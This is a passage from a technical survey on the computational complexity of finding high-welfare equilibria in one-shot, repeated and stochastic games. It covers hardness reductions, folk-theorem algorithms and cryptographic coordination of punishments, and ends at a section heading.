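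A correlated equilibrium is also easier to compute if agents consider only simple ways of disobeying their recommendations. Anagnostides and colleagues describe polynomial-time algorithms for games with linear payoffs in which each agent may change its plan only by a rule from a limited family, such as low-degree polynomials. But an agent given a full list of recommendations and their probabilities can often quickly compute its best reply to its own recommendation. A capable agent would therefore have little reason to limit itself to simple deviations unless something bound it to.

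## Finding an equilibrium with high welfare

Agents can reach an equilibrium without cooperating. Suppose two countries each keep a large army only because the other does. Neither gains by disarming alone, so they are in equilibrium, even if both would be richer and just as safe with no armies. The argument that capable agents cooperate by default holds only if they find the arrangement without armies.

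When a trusted source can send agents private signals and the payoffs fit in a table, a linear program finds the best correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Without such a source, or when the game is too large for a table, finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard in general, and in some games it is NP-hard to find any equilibrium better than the worst one.

### Gilboa and Zemel's result

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player table game has a Nash equilibrium with at least a given welfare. Their proof starts from the problem of finding a *clique*, a set of nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. The committee problem is the same problem, with people as nodes and a line between any two who get along.

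*Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) describes a modified version of the game. Each player names a node. If the two nodes are connected or identical, each player gets ½, plus a tiny bonus if the nodes are identical. A player can also bet on which node the other will name. A player who bets correctly takes *k*/2 from the other, but if the bet is wrong, both players get nothing.

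If Column names some node with probability much above 1/*k*, Row gains by betting on that node, so each player has to spread its choices over at least *k* nodes. High welfare also requires the players' nodes to be connected, and the bonus leads both players to choose the same nodes. An equilibrium with the target welfare therefore needs *k* nodes that are all connected to one another, which is a clique of size *k*.

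Gilboa and Zemel's original game is of little use for studying approximate answers, because shifting its payoffs so that none are negative leaves the good equilibrium barely better than another that always exists. With 100 nodes and *k* = 10, the good equilibrium gives each player about 10,001 and the other gives 10,000.

### Turning a formula into a game

In *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm turn a logical formula into a two-player game with two possible kinds of equilibrium, and they make the gap in payoffs between them as large as possible. The players do very well in one kind and get almost nothing in the other. The good kind exists exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula.

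Take a formula with two variables, *s* and *t*, and two clauses:

- "*s* is true or *t* is false"
- "*s* is false or *t* is true"

Both clauses hold when *s* and *t* have the same value. In the corresponding game, a player can name one of four literals ("*s* is true", "*s* is false", "*t* is true", "*t* is false"), one of the two variables, or one of the two clauses. There is also a default action. Row's payoffs are as follows, and Column's follow the same rules with the roles swapped:

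| Row's action | Column names a literal | Column names a variable or clause | Column plays the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | 1, or −2 if the two literals contradict each other | −2 | 0 |
| **Variable** | 2, or 0 if Column's literal is about that variable | −2 | 0 |
| **Clause** | 2, or 0 if the clause contains Column's literal | −2 | 0 |
| **Default** | 1 | 1 | ε |

Here ε is a small positive payoff, such as 0.01. With *n* variables instead of two, the 1s become *n* − 1, the 2s become *n*, and the −2s become *n* − 4.

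Suppose Column says "*s* is true" half the time and "*t* is true" the other half. If Row does the same, it always gets 1. Naming the variable *s* gives Row 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which also averages 1. Naming the variable *t* or either clause averages 1 too, since each clause contains exactly one of Column's two literals. The default also gives 1, and either of the other literals averages −0.5. Neither player can do better than 1, so both players mixing this way is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium has both players mix "*s* is false" and "*t* is false".

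Adding a third clause, "*s* is true or *t* is true", removes the all-false equilibrium, just as it stops the all-false assignment from satisfying the formula. If Column mixes "*s* is false" and "*t* is false", Row can name the new clause, which contains neither literal, and get 2 every time. A fourth clause, "*s* is false or *t* is false", removes the all-true equilibrium in the same way. No assignment satisfies all four clauses, and the only equilibrium left is for both players to choose the default and get ε.

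The remaining payoffs rule out any other equilibrium:

- If Column rarely says anything about *t*, Row can name the variable *t* and average more than 1.
- If the players' literals sometimes contradict each other, both average less than 1 and would do better with the default.
- If someone names a variable or clause, the two payoffs add up to at most 0, whereas two compatible literals give 2. When neither player uses the default, at least one must then average less than 1, so that player would switch to it.

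For a formula with 100 variables, the good equilibria give each player 99 and the default equilibrium gives each ε, which can be arbitrarily small. An algorithm that always found a Nash equilibrium with even a millionth of the highest possible welfare could therefore tell whether a formula is satisfiable. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of that welfare. The same applies to maximising one player's payoff, or that of the worse-off player. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or whether it has an efficient one.

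Wary players would choose the default even if they had found a satisfying assignment. The default does as well as naming literals from that assignment when the other player names literals, and strictly better if there is any chance that the other player will choose the default. To reach the equilibrium with high welfare, the players would therefore have to solve the formula and each be certain that the other will name literals.

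The result also depends on players responding to very small gains. In the game with 100 variables, suppose both players pick the same assignment, without checking whether it satisfies the formula, and mix evenly over its literals. Each gets 99. If the assignment violates a clause, a player can gain by naming that clause, but never gets more than 100. The gain is at most 1% of the range of payoffs, so players who ignore gains of that size get nearly the best possible outcome without having to find a satisfying assignment.

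### Settling for a good approximation

Allowing a fixed ε makes the general problem easier too. Lipton and colleagues' sampling search finds an ε-equilibrium with nearly the best welfare in quasi-polynomial time. If this problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which few theorists believe. Evidence that the search is close to the fastest possible therefore has to come from other assumptions.

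Hazan and Krauthgamer, in *How hard is it to approximate the best Nash equilibrium?*, start from the planted clique problem. In a random graph where each pair of nodes is connected with probability one half, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ *n* nodes. Someone then secretly connects all the nodes in a somewhat larger set, and the task is to find that set. Known polynomial-time algorithms succeed only if the planted clique has roughly √*n* nodes or more. For a million nodes, that is about 1,000, while natural cliques have at most about 40. The *planted clique conjecture* is that finding much smaller planted cliques takes quasi-polynomial time.

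Hazan and Krauthgamer proved that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium with welfare within ε of the best is as hard as finding a planted clique whose size is a constant times log *n*. As in Gilboa and Zemel's game, players earn money by naming connected nodes. They can also choose from many extra actions, each of which pays off against a random set of nodes. If Column used only a few nodes, some extra action would pay off against all of them, and Row would switch to it. The players must therefore spread their play over many nodes, and high welfare requires most pairs of those nodes to be connected. Only about half the pairs in a random graph are connected, so a much denser group reveals the planted clique.

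Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, showed that this difficulty begins as soon as ε falls below ½. A polynomial-time algorithm finds a ½-equilibrium with at least the welfare of the best exact equilibrium, but for any fixed ε below ½, finding an ε-equilibrium with nearly that welfare is as hard as finding a planted clique. Li and Li's algorithm finds some ε-equilibrium in polynomial time for ε just above 0.30954. For ε between 0.30954 and ½, agents can therefore find an approximate equilibrium quickly but, if the planted clique conjecture holds, not always one with nearly the welfare of the best exact equilibrium.

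Some games have an equilibrium in which the players average, say, 0.99 out of a possible 1. Austrin and colleagues show that, for small ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of such a game in which the players average even 0.01 is as hard as finding a planted clique.

The planted clique conjecture concerns random graphs, which is a weakness because random instances of hard problems often turn out to be easy. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(logn)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) replaced it with the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three literals per clause, takes exponential time in the worst case. ETH is unproven and has recently been disputed.

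The proof uses a quiz for two partners, Alice and Bob. They agree on a strategy, and a referee then questions them separately to find out whether they have a satisfying assignment for a formula with *m* variables. The referee asks each of them about roughly √*m* variables, chosen independently at random. This gives about *m* pairs of variables, so at least one pair probably shares a constraint, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd probably share a birthday. Partners without a satisfying assignment will then often give answers that violate a constraint. If the referee asked each partner about only one variable, the two variables would rarely share a constraint, so the answers would reveal little.

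The two players of the final game take the roles of Alice and Bob. A zero-sum side game replaces the referee by making each player's questions unpredictable. If the formula is satisfiable, the game has an equilibrium with the highest possible welfare. If not, then for some constant ε, every ε-equilibrium has much lower welfare.

Each list of answers covers about √*m* variables, so the game has roughly 2 to the power √*m* actions, as in Rubinstein's proof. A polynomial-time algorithm that finds nearly optimal ε-equilibria for small enough ε would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows.

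Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, point out that this proof gives a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper claims. They prove a stronger bound, which applies for every ε below 1/8. The size of ε matters because Rubinstein showed, under the stronger assumption PPAD-ETH, that finding any ε-equilibrium is hard when ε is tiny. Nobody has shown this for an ε of 0.12, so the difficulty there comes from requiring high welfare. Deligkas and colleagues prove the same bound for deciding whether some ε-equilibrium gives both players at least a given payoff, which is closer to what two negotiators would ask.

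Agents can do better if they accept a larger ε and a weaker guarantee. Deligkas and colleagues cite work by Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński showing that any polynomial-time algorithm for ε-equilibria can be adapted to guarantee a constant fraction of the best welfare, with a slightly larger ε. One simple method is for each player to shift a small probability δ to their action in the cell of the table with the highest welfare. This raises ε by at most 2δ, and the players reach that cell with probability at least δ². With δ = 0.01, this guarantees only one ten-thousandth of the best welfare, which may be too little to be useful.

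### When only the worst equilibrium is easy to find

The "ellipsoid against hope" method finds some correlated equilibrium in many succinct games. But Papadimitriou and Roughgarden also proved that finding the one with the highest welfare is NP-hard in several common kinds of these games, including network and congestion games.

Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, asked whether agents could at least find a fairly good coarse correlated equilibrium. They proved that in succinct games it is NP-hard to find one with higher welfare than the worst.

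Their proof starts with a team problem. Suppose ten agents each choose an action, and every combination of actions, or plan, produces some total payoff. The question is whether any plan produces at least 8, and for many succinct games that question is NP-hard. Now change the game so that the agents share the total equally, and give each agent the extra option of leaving:

- If one agent leaves, it gets 0.8 and the others get nothing.
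- If two or more leave, each of them gets 0.08 and anyone who stays gets nothing.

Everyone leaving is an equilibrium, since an agent that stayed behind would get nothing. Welfare in this equilibrium is 0.8, the lowest of any equilibrium, because an agent can guarantee itself at least 0.08 by always leaving. If some plan produces 8 or more, following the best plan is also an equilibrium, because each agent gets at least 0.8, the most it could get by leaving alone.

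Suppose instead that no plan produces 8. Whenever the agents follow a plan, each gets less than 0.8 and would have done better to leave. When someone else has left, leaving is still at least as good as staying. So if the agents ever follow a plan, each would gain by committing in advance to leave. An equilibrium better than the worst therefore exists exactly when some plan produces 8, and anyone who could find such equilibria quickly could solve the team problem.

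The same game also rules out fast algorithms for finding fairer or more efficient equilibria, unless P = NP. The agents share every plan's total equally, so raising the worst-off agent's payoff above its minimum is as hard as raising welfare. An algorithm that found any *Pareto-efficient* coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning one where no other such equilibrium makes some agents better off without making others worse off, would also determine whether a plan reaches the target. Finding correlated equilibria with these properties is no easier, since each is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

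With *n* players, it remains hard to find an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium with more than twice the welfare of the worst equilibrium, even when the approximation allows a small error of ε = 1/(2*n*²). This is 0.005 for ten players and one in two million for 1,000. The theorem does not cover agents that tolerate a moderate ε that stays fixed as their number grows. In the example, agents that ignored gains of 0.1 would stick to a plan that produced 7, because leaving would raise their payoff only from 0.7 to 0.8.

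### Learning a good equilibrium

Anagnostides and colleagues (2024) study how many rounds no-regret learners need to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium with nearly the best welfare in a two-player game given as a payoff table. A linear program could find the best such equilibrium directly, so any difficulty comes from learning.

The players choose their mixed strategies independently in each round, so a record of *T* rounds is an average of *T* pairs of independent strategies. With only one round, the players would need a Nash equilibrium with high welfare, which is NP-hard to find. When each player has *n* actions, a suitable weighting of *n* pairs can reproduce any joint distribution, because each pair can combine one of Row's actions with the distribution of Column's actions given that action.

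Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem stays NP-hard as the number of rounds increases from one to nearly *n*. For any constant δ above 0, finding a nearly best equilibrium of the kind that *n*^(1−δ) rounds can produce is NP-hard, even if the players know the whole game and coordinate fully. This result requires high precision, with errors no larger than one over some fixed power of *n*. The planted clique conjecture implies that the problem takes quasi-polynomial time with coarser precision and a fixed number of rounds.

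This limit matters little for software. Two programs with 1,000 actions each can play 1,000 rounds in moments, and by then each could have tried every action and learned its whole payoff table. It matters more when each round takes a long time, such as a year of trade between two countries.

### Games where good equilibria are within reach

Some succinct games have enough structure to avoid these results. In an *aggregative game*, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and a short summary of what everyone does. For example, if 100 farmers each bring a whole number of tonnes of wheat, from 0 to 10, to a market, the price depends on the total. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ combinations of choices, but only 1,001 possible totals.

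Barman and Ligett use this to find an ε-correlated equilibrium with welfare within ε of the best. Their algorithm builds a list of combinations of actions, from which a signal source will draw at random. At each step, it finds which deviations would be profitable and how far welfare falls short, then adds the combination that best corrects these faults. To find that combination, it fixes a total and goes through the players one at a time, keeping only the best way to reach each running total. The running time is polynomial in the number of players, the number of actions and 1/ε. The summary must contain a fixed number of figures, because the number of possible summaries grows exponentially with the number of figures.

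A network of agents can also be manageable if it is close to a tree. Suppose 100 agents stand in a line and each affects only its neighbours. An algorithm can start at one end and record in a table the best result so far for each action the next agent might take, without considering all 100 agents at once. *Treewidth* measures how far a network is from being a tree. With two actions per agent, the tables have about 16 entries at a treewidth of 3 and about 10¹⁵ at a treewidth of 50.

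Papadimitriou and Roughgarden gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best correlated equilibrium in networks of bounded treewidth. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how to compute, in similar networks, the highest welfare possible when no player can gain more than a chosen amount by deviating. Agents could use this to see how much welfare they would get by allowing slightly larger gains from deviating.

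In other games, no equilibrium is very bad, so the agents can settle for any of them. The *price of anarchy* is the ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Suppose 100 radio stations each choose one of two channels, and a station earns 1 for every neighbour on the other channel. Whatever the neighbours do, at least one of the channels will differ from at least half of theirs on average. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no station can gain by committing to a single channel, so each must already earn at least half its number of neighbours on average. A station can never earn more than its number of neighbours, so the price of anarchy is at most 2, and no-regret learners will approach at least half of the best welfare.

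The ratio can be much larger. Suppose 100 firms equally split the cost of a cable that costs $100 million a year, and a new cable would cost only $1 million a year. Each firm pays $1 million now and would pay the same if it moved to the new cable alone, so no firm gains by moving. If they all moved, each would pay $10,000. Any of the firms could work out this better equilibrium in a minute. A high price of anarchy means that a bad equilibrium exists, but a good one may still be easy to find.

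### Choosing a joint plan and enforcing it by contract

In a table game, agents that can enforce contracts can commit to the cell with the highest welfare. This removes the difficulty from Conitzer and Sandholm's game. If both players sign a contract to say "*s* is true", each gets the most that any outcome can give them both, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

If the best cell leaves one party worse off than it would be without a deal, the contract can include a payment to that party. If payments are impossible, a small linear program finds the best lottery over cells that gives each party at least what it could expect without a deal.

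In succinct games, choosing the best plan is often NP-hard in itself. For example, maximising the radio stations' welfare means splitting the network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, which is the NP-hard problem of *maximum cut*. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's optimal correlated equilibria are hard to find for the same reason, because in games where the best plan is itself an equilibrium, finding the best equilibrium means finding the best plan.

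A contract still helps, because it lets the agents adopt a good plan even if it isn't the best one. In Barman and Ligett's game, suppose the ten agents know a plan that produces 7 but none that reaches the target of 8. Without a contract, each would rather leave and get 0.8 than stay and get 0.7. If they all leave, each gets 0.08 instead of the 0.7 they would get under a contract. Barman and Ligett note that finding an equilibrium better than the worst one can remain hard even when an algorithm can quickly find a plan with a guaranteed share of the best welfare, and in such games agents gain a lot from being able to enforce a contract.

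The share of the maximum welfare that agents can secure varies widely between games. The radio stations can start from any arrangement and let one station at a time switch whenever that increases its earnings. Each switch adds at least one link between the groups, so the process stops quickly, and at least half of all links then run between them. Now suppose 1,000 agents could join a project that pays each member equally and fails if any two members are incompatible. Maximising welfare then means finding the largest clique, which is the largest group whose members are all compatible. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a theorem by David Zuckerman that for *n* nodes it is NP-hard to guarantee a clique within a factor of *n*^(1−δ) of the largest, for any constant δ above 0. A contract could hold a compatible group together, but the agents may be unable to find one anywhere near the largest possible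 size. A single planner who controlled all 1,000 agents would have the same difficulty, so conflict between the agents does not cause it.

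## Computing equilibria of repeated games

Agents that cannot sign contracts may still be able to hold each other to a joint plan if they expect to meet again, because each can threaten to retaliate. The folk theorem shows that patient agents can use such threats to sustain almost any outcome that all of them prefer to being punished. With two players, the threats also make good equilibria easy to compute. With three or more, finding even one equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, but it becomes easy if the players have limited computing power and can use encryption to coordinate their punishments.

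### The folk theorem

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, called the *stage game*, round after round, and see what everyone did after each round. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 measures how much they value the future. If a player's payoffs are *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, its average discounted payoff is

(1 − γ)(*u*₀ + γ*u*₁ + γ²*u*₂ + …).

Economists usually treat γ as a measure of patience. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) suggests that a more natural interpretation for artificial agents is the probability that the game continues for another round, since a machine can always break down. Under this interpretation, a game with γ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average.

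Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which averages

5(1 − γ) + γ = 5 − 4γ.

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, which means γ ≥ 1/2. Delaying the defection doesn't help, because the player faces the same comparison whenever it defects. The threat is credible, since a player whose opponent always defects can do no better than to defect too.

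Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment is milder. Under tit-for-tat, each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so cooperation requires 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3.

The players must also not know which round is the last. Conitzer gives the standard argument in the lecture slides *Repeated games*. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

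The folk theorem generalises the example. A player's *punishment level* is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it plays its best reply to their strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1. Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can achieve them on average by rotating through the outcomes of the stage game. According to the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its punishment level. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it.

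In repeated Chicken, for example, both drivers can yield in every round. A driver who drives on gets 7 once, but the other driver can then drive on in every later round, which limits the first driver to at most 2 a round. Yielding is at least as good when 6 ≥ 7(1 − γ) + 2γ, so a discount factor of γ = 1/5 is enough. In the one-off game, the drivers needed a binding agreement to get 6 each.

The folk theorem also allows much worse outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can defect in every other round while Column always cooperates. Row then averages about 4 and Column about 1.5, which is still better for Column than permanent punishment. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that the agents choose it.

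### An efficient algorithm for two players

Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into an algorithm for two-player table games. The players care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds, so a gain in a single round counts for nothing. The algorithm has three steps:

1. *Compute the punishment levels.* To find Row's, treat the game as if Column cared only about minimising Row's payoff. This is a two-player zero-sum game, so a linear program finds both Row's punishment level and the strategy with which Column can enforce it. A second linear program does the same for Column.
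2. *Choose a target.* Find feasible payoffs that give both players at least their punishment levels. Such payoffs always exist, because each player can guarantee itself its own level.
3. *Add the threats.* The players rotate through outcomes on a fixed schedule that averages to the target. If one of them departs from the schedule, the other switches to the punishment strategy.

Suppose two firms can each hold the other to 2 a year. Their best joint options pay 10 to the first firm and 2 to the second, or 2 to the first and 6 to the second. If they use the first option one year in three and the second option in the other years, each averages 14/3 a year. Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, call this the *egalitarian point*, the feasible outcome that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their punishment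 levels. If both firms follow this rule, they pick the same target without bargaining.

A one-shot equilibrium is harder to find because each player's action must be a best reply to the other's current strategy, which leads to equations that multiply the two players' unknown probabilities. In a repeated game, an action can be a poor reply in the current round as long as the threat of punishment makes deviating worse overall. Only the punishments have to be optimal against an opponent, and those come from solving zero-sum games.

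The same approach finds the equilibrium with the highest welfare, a problem that is NP-hard in one-shot games. A linear program can find the highest-welfare lottery over the cells of the payoff table, among those that give both players at least their punishment levels. The players can then turn the lottery into a schedule. For example, in Conitzer and Sandholm's game for a formula with 100 variables, both players can say the same literal in every round and get 99 each. A player who deviates gets at most 100 once and then almost nothing, because the other switches to the default. This is an equilibrium for any γ above a threshold slightly over 0.01, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

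### Why punishing is harder with three players

With three players, two must punish the third together. If they randomise independently, the probability of each combination of their actions is a product of two unknowns, so the linear program no longer works. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that computing the punishment level precisely is NP-hard in this case.

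The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured red, green and blue so that no two connected nodes have the same colour. In the corresponding game, two punishers each name a node and a colour, and the third player guesses which node one of them has named. The third player gets 1 if the guess is right, or if the punishers give the same node two different colours or give two connected nodes the same colour. Otherwise it gets 0.

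If the graph has *n* nodes and a valid colouring exists, the punishers can each pick a node at random and name its colour in that colouring. They never contradict the colouring, so the third player wins only by correctly guessing a node, with probability 1/*n*. If no valid colouring exists, the third player can always get at least 1/*n* + 1/(3*n*²). If one punisher names some node unusually often, the third player guesses that node. Otherwise both punishers spread their choices almost evenly, so every pair of nodes comes up fairly often, and some pairs must contain a contradiction.

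For ten nodes, the two punishment levels are 0.1 and at least 0.1033. This difference would rarely matter in practice. Agents also need only a punishment that makes deviating unprofitable, which need not be the harshest possible. Borgs and colleagues accept that the colouring result is "no real obstacle" to finding an equilibrium, and prove a stronger result that does not depend on computing punishment levels.

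### Hiding a one-shot game in a repeated one

The stronger result adds a player to any one-shot game with *k* players. Borgs and colleagues call this player the *kibitzer*, a name for someone who gives unwanted advice at a card table. In each round, the original players choose their actions, and at the same time the kibitzer names one of them and suggests an alternative action. The named player pays the kibitzer whatever the player would have gained by following the suggestion. If the suggestion would have made the player worse off, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. Nobody else pays or receives anything.

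Suppose the original game is Chicken and both drivers yield. The kibitzer can earn 7 − 6 = 1 by suggesting that Row drive on. If instead Row yields and Column drives on, which is an equilibrium of Chicken, the kibitzer loses 2 by suggesting that Row drive on and gains nothing from any other suggestion.

In any equilibrium of the repeated version, the original players must play a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round that can occur:

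- An original player can avoid losing money on average by playing a best reply to the other original players, since no suggestion would then have been an improvement.
- The kibitzer can also avoid losing money, by always naming Row and drawing its suggestion from Row's own mixed strategy. Row would have earned the same on average by following the suggestion, so the expected payment is zero.
- The payments always add up to zero. Since nobody has to accept a loss, everyone's average payoff in equilibrium is exactly zero.
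- If the original players were not in equilibrium in some round, the kibitzer could suggest a profitable deviation in that round and copy Row's strategy from then on. Its average payoff would be above zero, which is a contradiction.

Threats do not help because the other players cannot push the kibitzer below zero, and zero is what it already gets.

An efficient algorithm for three-player repeated games would therefore solve two-player one-shot games. One would add a kibitzer to the two-player game as the third player and ask the algorithm for an approximate equilibrium, which consists of three programs that choose actions. One would then run the programs for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, replacing the kibitzer's action in each round with its most profitable suggestion. In equilibrium the kibitzer can gain very little on average, so the other two players are probably close to a Nash equilibrium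 in at least one round. Each round is easy to check, and one can start again if none qualifies.

This makes the problem PPAD-hard under randomised reductions, even when all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1 and the equilibrium need only be approximate, with ε = 1/*n*ᶜ for some constant *c*. The simulation is efficient only if 1/(1 − γ) is at most polynomial in *n*, so the proof does not cover players with exponentially long horizons. Finding an equilibrium of a repeated game is no harder than finding one of the one-shot game, because playing a one-shot equilibrium in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

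Borgs and colleagues also argue that if an efficient learning method were a best response to itself in every game, players who all used it would be in equilibrium, and anyone could find that equilibrium by running the method. So if PPAD problems are hard, then in some games with three or more players, an agent whose opponents all use no-regret learning would do better to use a different method.

The theorem has little bearing on games in which cooperation is valuable. Everyone gets zero in every equilibrium of the kibitzer's game, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. Borgs and colleagues show how to add a small gain from cooperation by letting each player reduce everyone else's payoff without lowering its own, but the reduction must be smaller than a fraction of ε. Adding large bonuses that depend only on the other players' actions doesn't change the equilibria of a one-shot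 game. In a repeated game, however, players can threaten to withhold these bonuses. If patient players could do so without lowering their own payoffs, they could enforce almost any fixed plan, and an equilibrium would be easy to find.

Borgs and colleagues also looked for common types of games in which punishments are easier to compute. Computing them remains NP-hard in symmetric three-player games and in network congestion games, where the punishers try to choose routes that delay one traveller as much as possible. Punishments are easy to approximate in games where each player has a few actions and cares only about how many others choose each one, but researchers could already find approximate one-shot equilibria of those games.

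### Coordinating punishments in secret

The punishers in the colouring game would have no difficulty if they could secretly agree in each round to name the same randomly chosen node and the same colour. They would never contradict each other, even if the graph has no valid colouring, and the third player would guess correctly with probability 1/*n*. In general, punishers who share secret random numbers can act as a single opponent. Their target then faces a two-player zero-sum game, and a linear program finds the best punishment. But in a repeated game all moves are public, so the target can see anything the punishers tell each other through their moves.

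Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, solve this problem with public-key encryption. Each recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key, without which nobody can feasibly decrypt it. Their strategy has three phases:

1. The players repeat a fixed sequence of actions that gives everyone at least their punishment level.
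2. If someone deviates, each of the others generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one through its moves, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. One punisher then picks a random number, the *seed*, and sends it to the others in encrypted form, again through its moves.
3. The punishers feed the seed and the number of the current round into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who does not know the seed. They use each output to choose their joint punishment for that round, and continue forever.

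The deviator sees every message but cannot predict the punishments unless it can break the encryption. Halpern and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute this strategy and that the strategy is an ε-equilibrium, where ε can be one over any chosen polynomial in the size of the game.

Their notion of equilibrium differs from the usual one because it considers only deviations that a program can carry out in polynomial time. Since polynomial time has no meaning for a single game of fixed size, the definition covers a sequence of ever larger games. No polynomial-time deviation may gain a player more than ε once the games are large enough. Players may also remember private information from earlier rounds, such as secret keys, which the programs in Borgs and colleagues' model cannot do.

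In the kibitzer's game, if the kibitzer deviates, Row and Column can use the secret seed to draw their actions from a coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game. The kibitzer cannot predict their actions, so it can only suggest a fixed action, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium no fixed action gains anything on average. Row and Column therefore never have to find a Nash equilibrium. A kibitzer with unlimited computing power could work out the seed, predict their actions and suggest profitable changes, so the strategy is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, and the two theorems are consistent.

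Limits on computation make an equilibrium easier to find here because they also apply to the deviator, though they usually make equilibria harder to reach. Capable agents could therefore use this method as long as none of them can break the encryption. If P = NP, public-key encryption would be impossible, but equilibria would be easy to compute without it.

The phases can also support good outcomes. Halpern and colleagues base the fixed sequence on a correlated equilibrium, but the proof only requires that no player fall below their punishment level. The players could instead use the highest-welfare lottery that meets this condition, which a linear program can find from the payoff table.

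The number of players must stay fixed as the games grow, because the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. For larger groups, the method works in networks where each player's payoff depends on a limited number of neighbours, since only those neighbours need to coordinate a punishment. The players must also be very patient. With three players, ten actions each, payoffs from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the bounds in the proof require the game to last more than three million rounds on average. Much of this comes from the length of the fixed sequence, which has to reproduce the proportions of a lottery. Publishing a 2,000-bit key at one bit per round takes another 2,000 rounds. Programs that trade thousands of times a second could play millions of rounds, but countries that negotiate once a year could not. Agents that can message each other outside the game can exchange the seed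 much faster.

Punishing someone forever may also hurt the punishers, so the threat may not be credible. Halpern and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the players punish for a limited number of rounds and then return to the original sequence. They prove that after any history, and whatever the players have stored in memory, no polynomial-time deviation gains more than ε. One complication is that once a player has published a key, there is always a short program that contains the matching secret key, even if nobody could find that program efficiently. The players avoid this by replacing their keys before anyone could gain much from knowing one.

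### Games whose state changes

In many long interactions, what the players do now changes the game they face later. For example, two countries that fish the same waters face different choices when fish stocks are healthy than when they are depleted. A *stochastic game*, or *Markov game*, has a set of states, each with its own actions and payoffs, and the players' actions affect which state comes next.

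Much of the theory concerns *stationary* strategies, which depend only on the current state. When players discount the future, an equilibrium in stationary strategies always exists. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, prove that finding one is PPAD-complete in two-player games where only one player chooses an action in each state. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in these games is still PPAD-hard for any ε below about 0.0006. Earlier researchers had shown this only for some unspecified ε.

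For a table game, the sampling search finds an ε-equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time when ε is fixed. It does not help with stochastic games because they are succinct, and the number of stationary strategies grows exponentially with the number of states. The problem is even harder with more players. Hansen and Nie construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium uses irrational probabilities. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

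But cooperative agents would often want a non-stationary equilibrium, because a stationary strategy cannot punish a past defection unless the defection changed the state. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, is a stochastic game with a single state, so its only stationary equilibrium is to defect forever.

When two players can use threats based on past behaviour, good equilibria may again be easy to find. Munoz de Cote and Littman extend Littman and Stone's method to two players who repeatedly play a complete stochastic game from the same starting state. The algorithm computes each player's punishment level by solving a zero-sum stochastic game, which an older method can solve to any desired accuracy. To find good joint plans, it treats the two players as a single planner who maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs. It then adjusts the weights until the payoffs are close to the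 egalitarian point.

Each adjustment at least halves the area left to search. If payoffs run from 0 to 100, about 15 adjustments locate the egalitarian point to within 1. Munoz de Cote and Littman tested the method on small grid games in which two players walk towards goals and can get in each other's way. The method found strategies with higher welfare than competing algorithms did.

### Learning independently in Markov games

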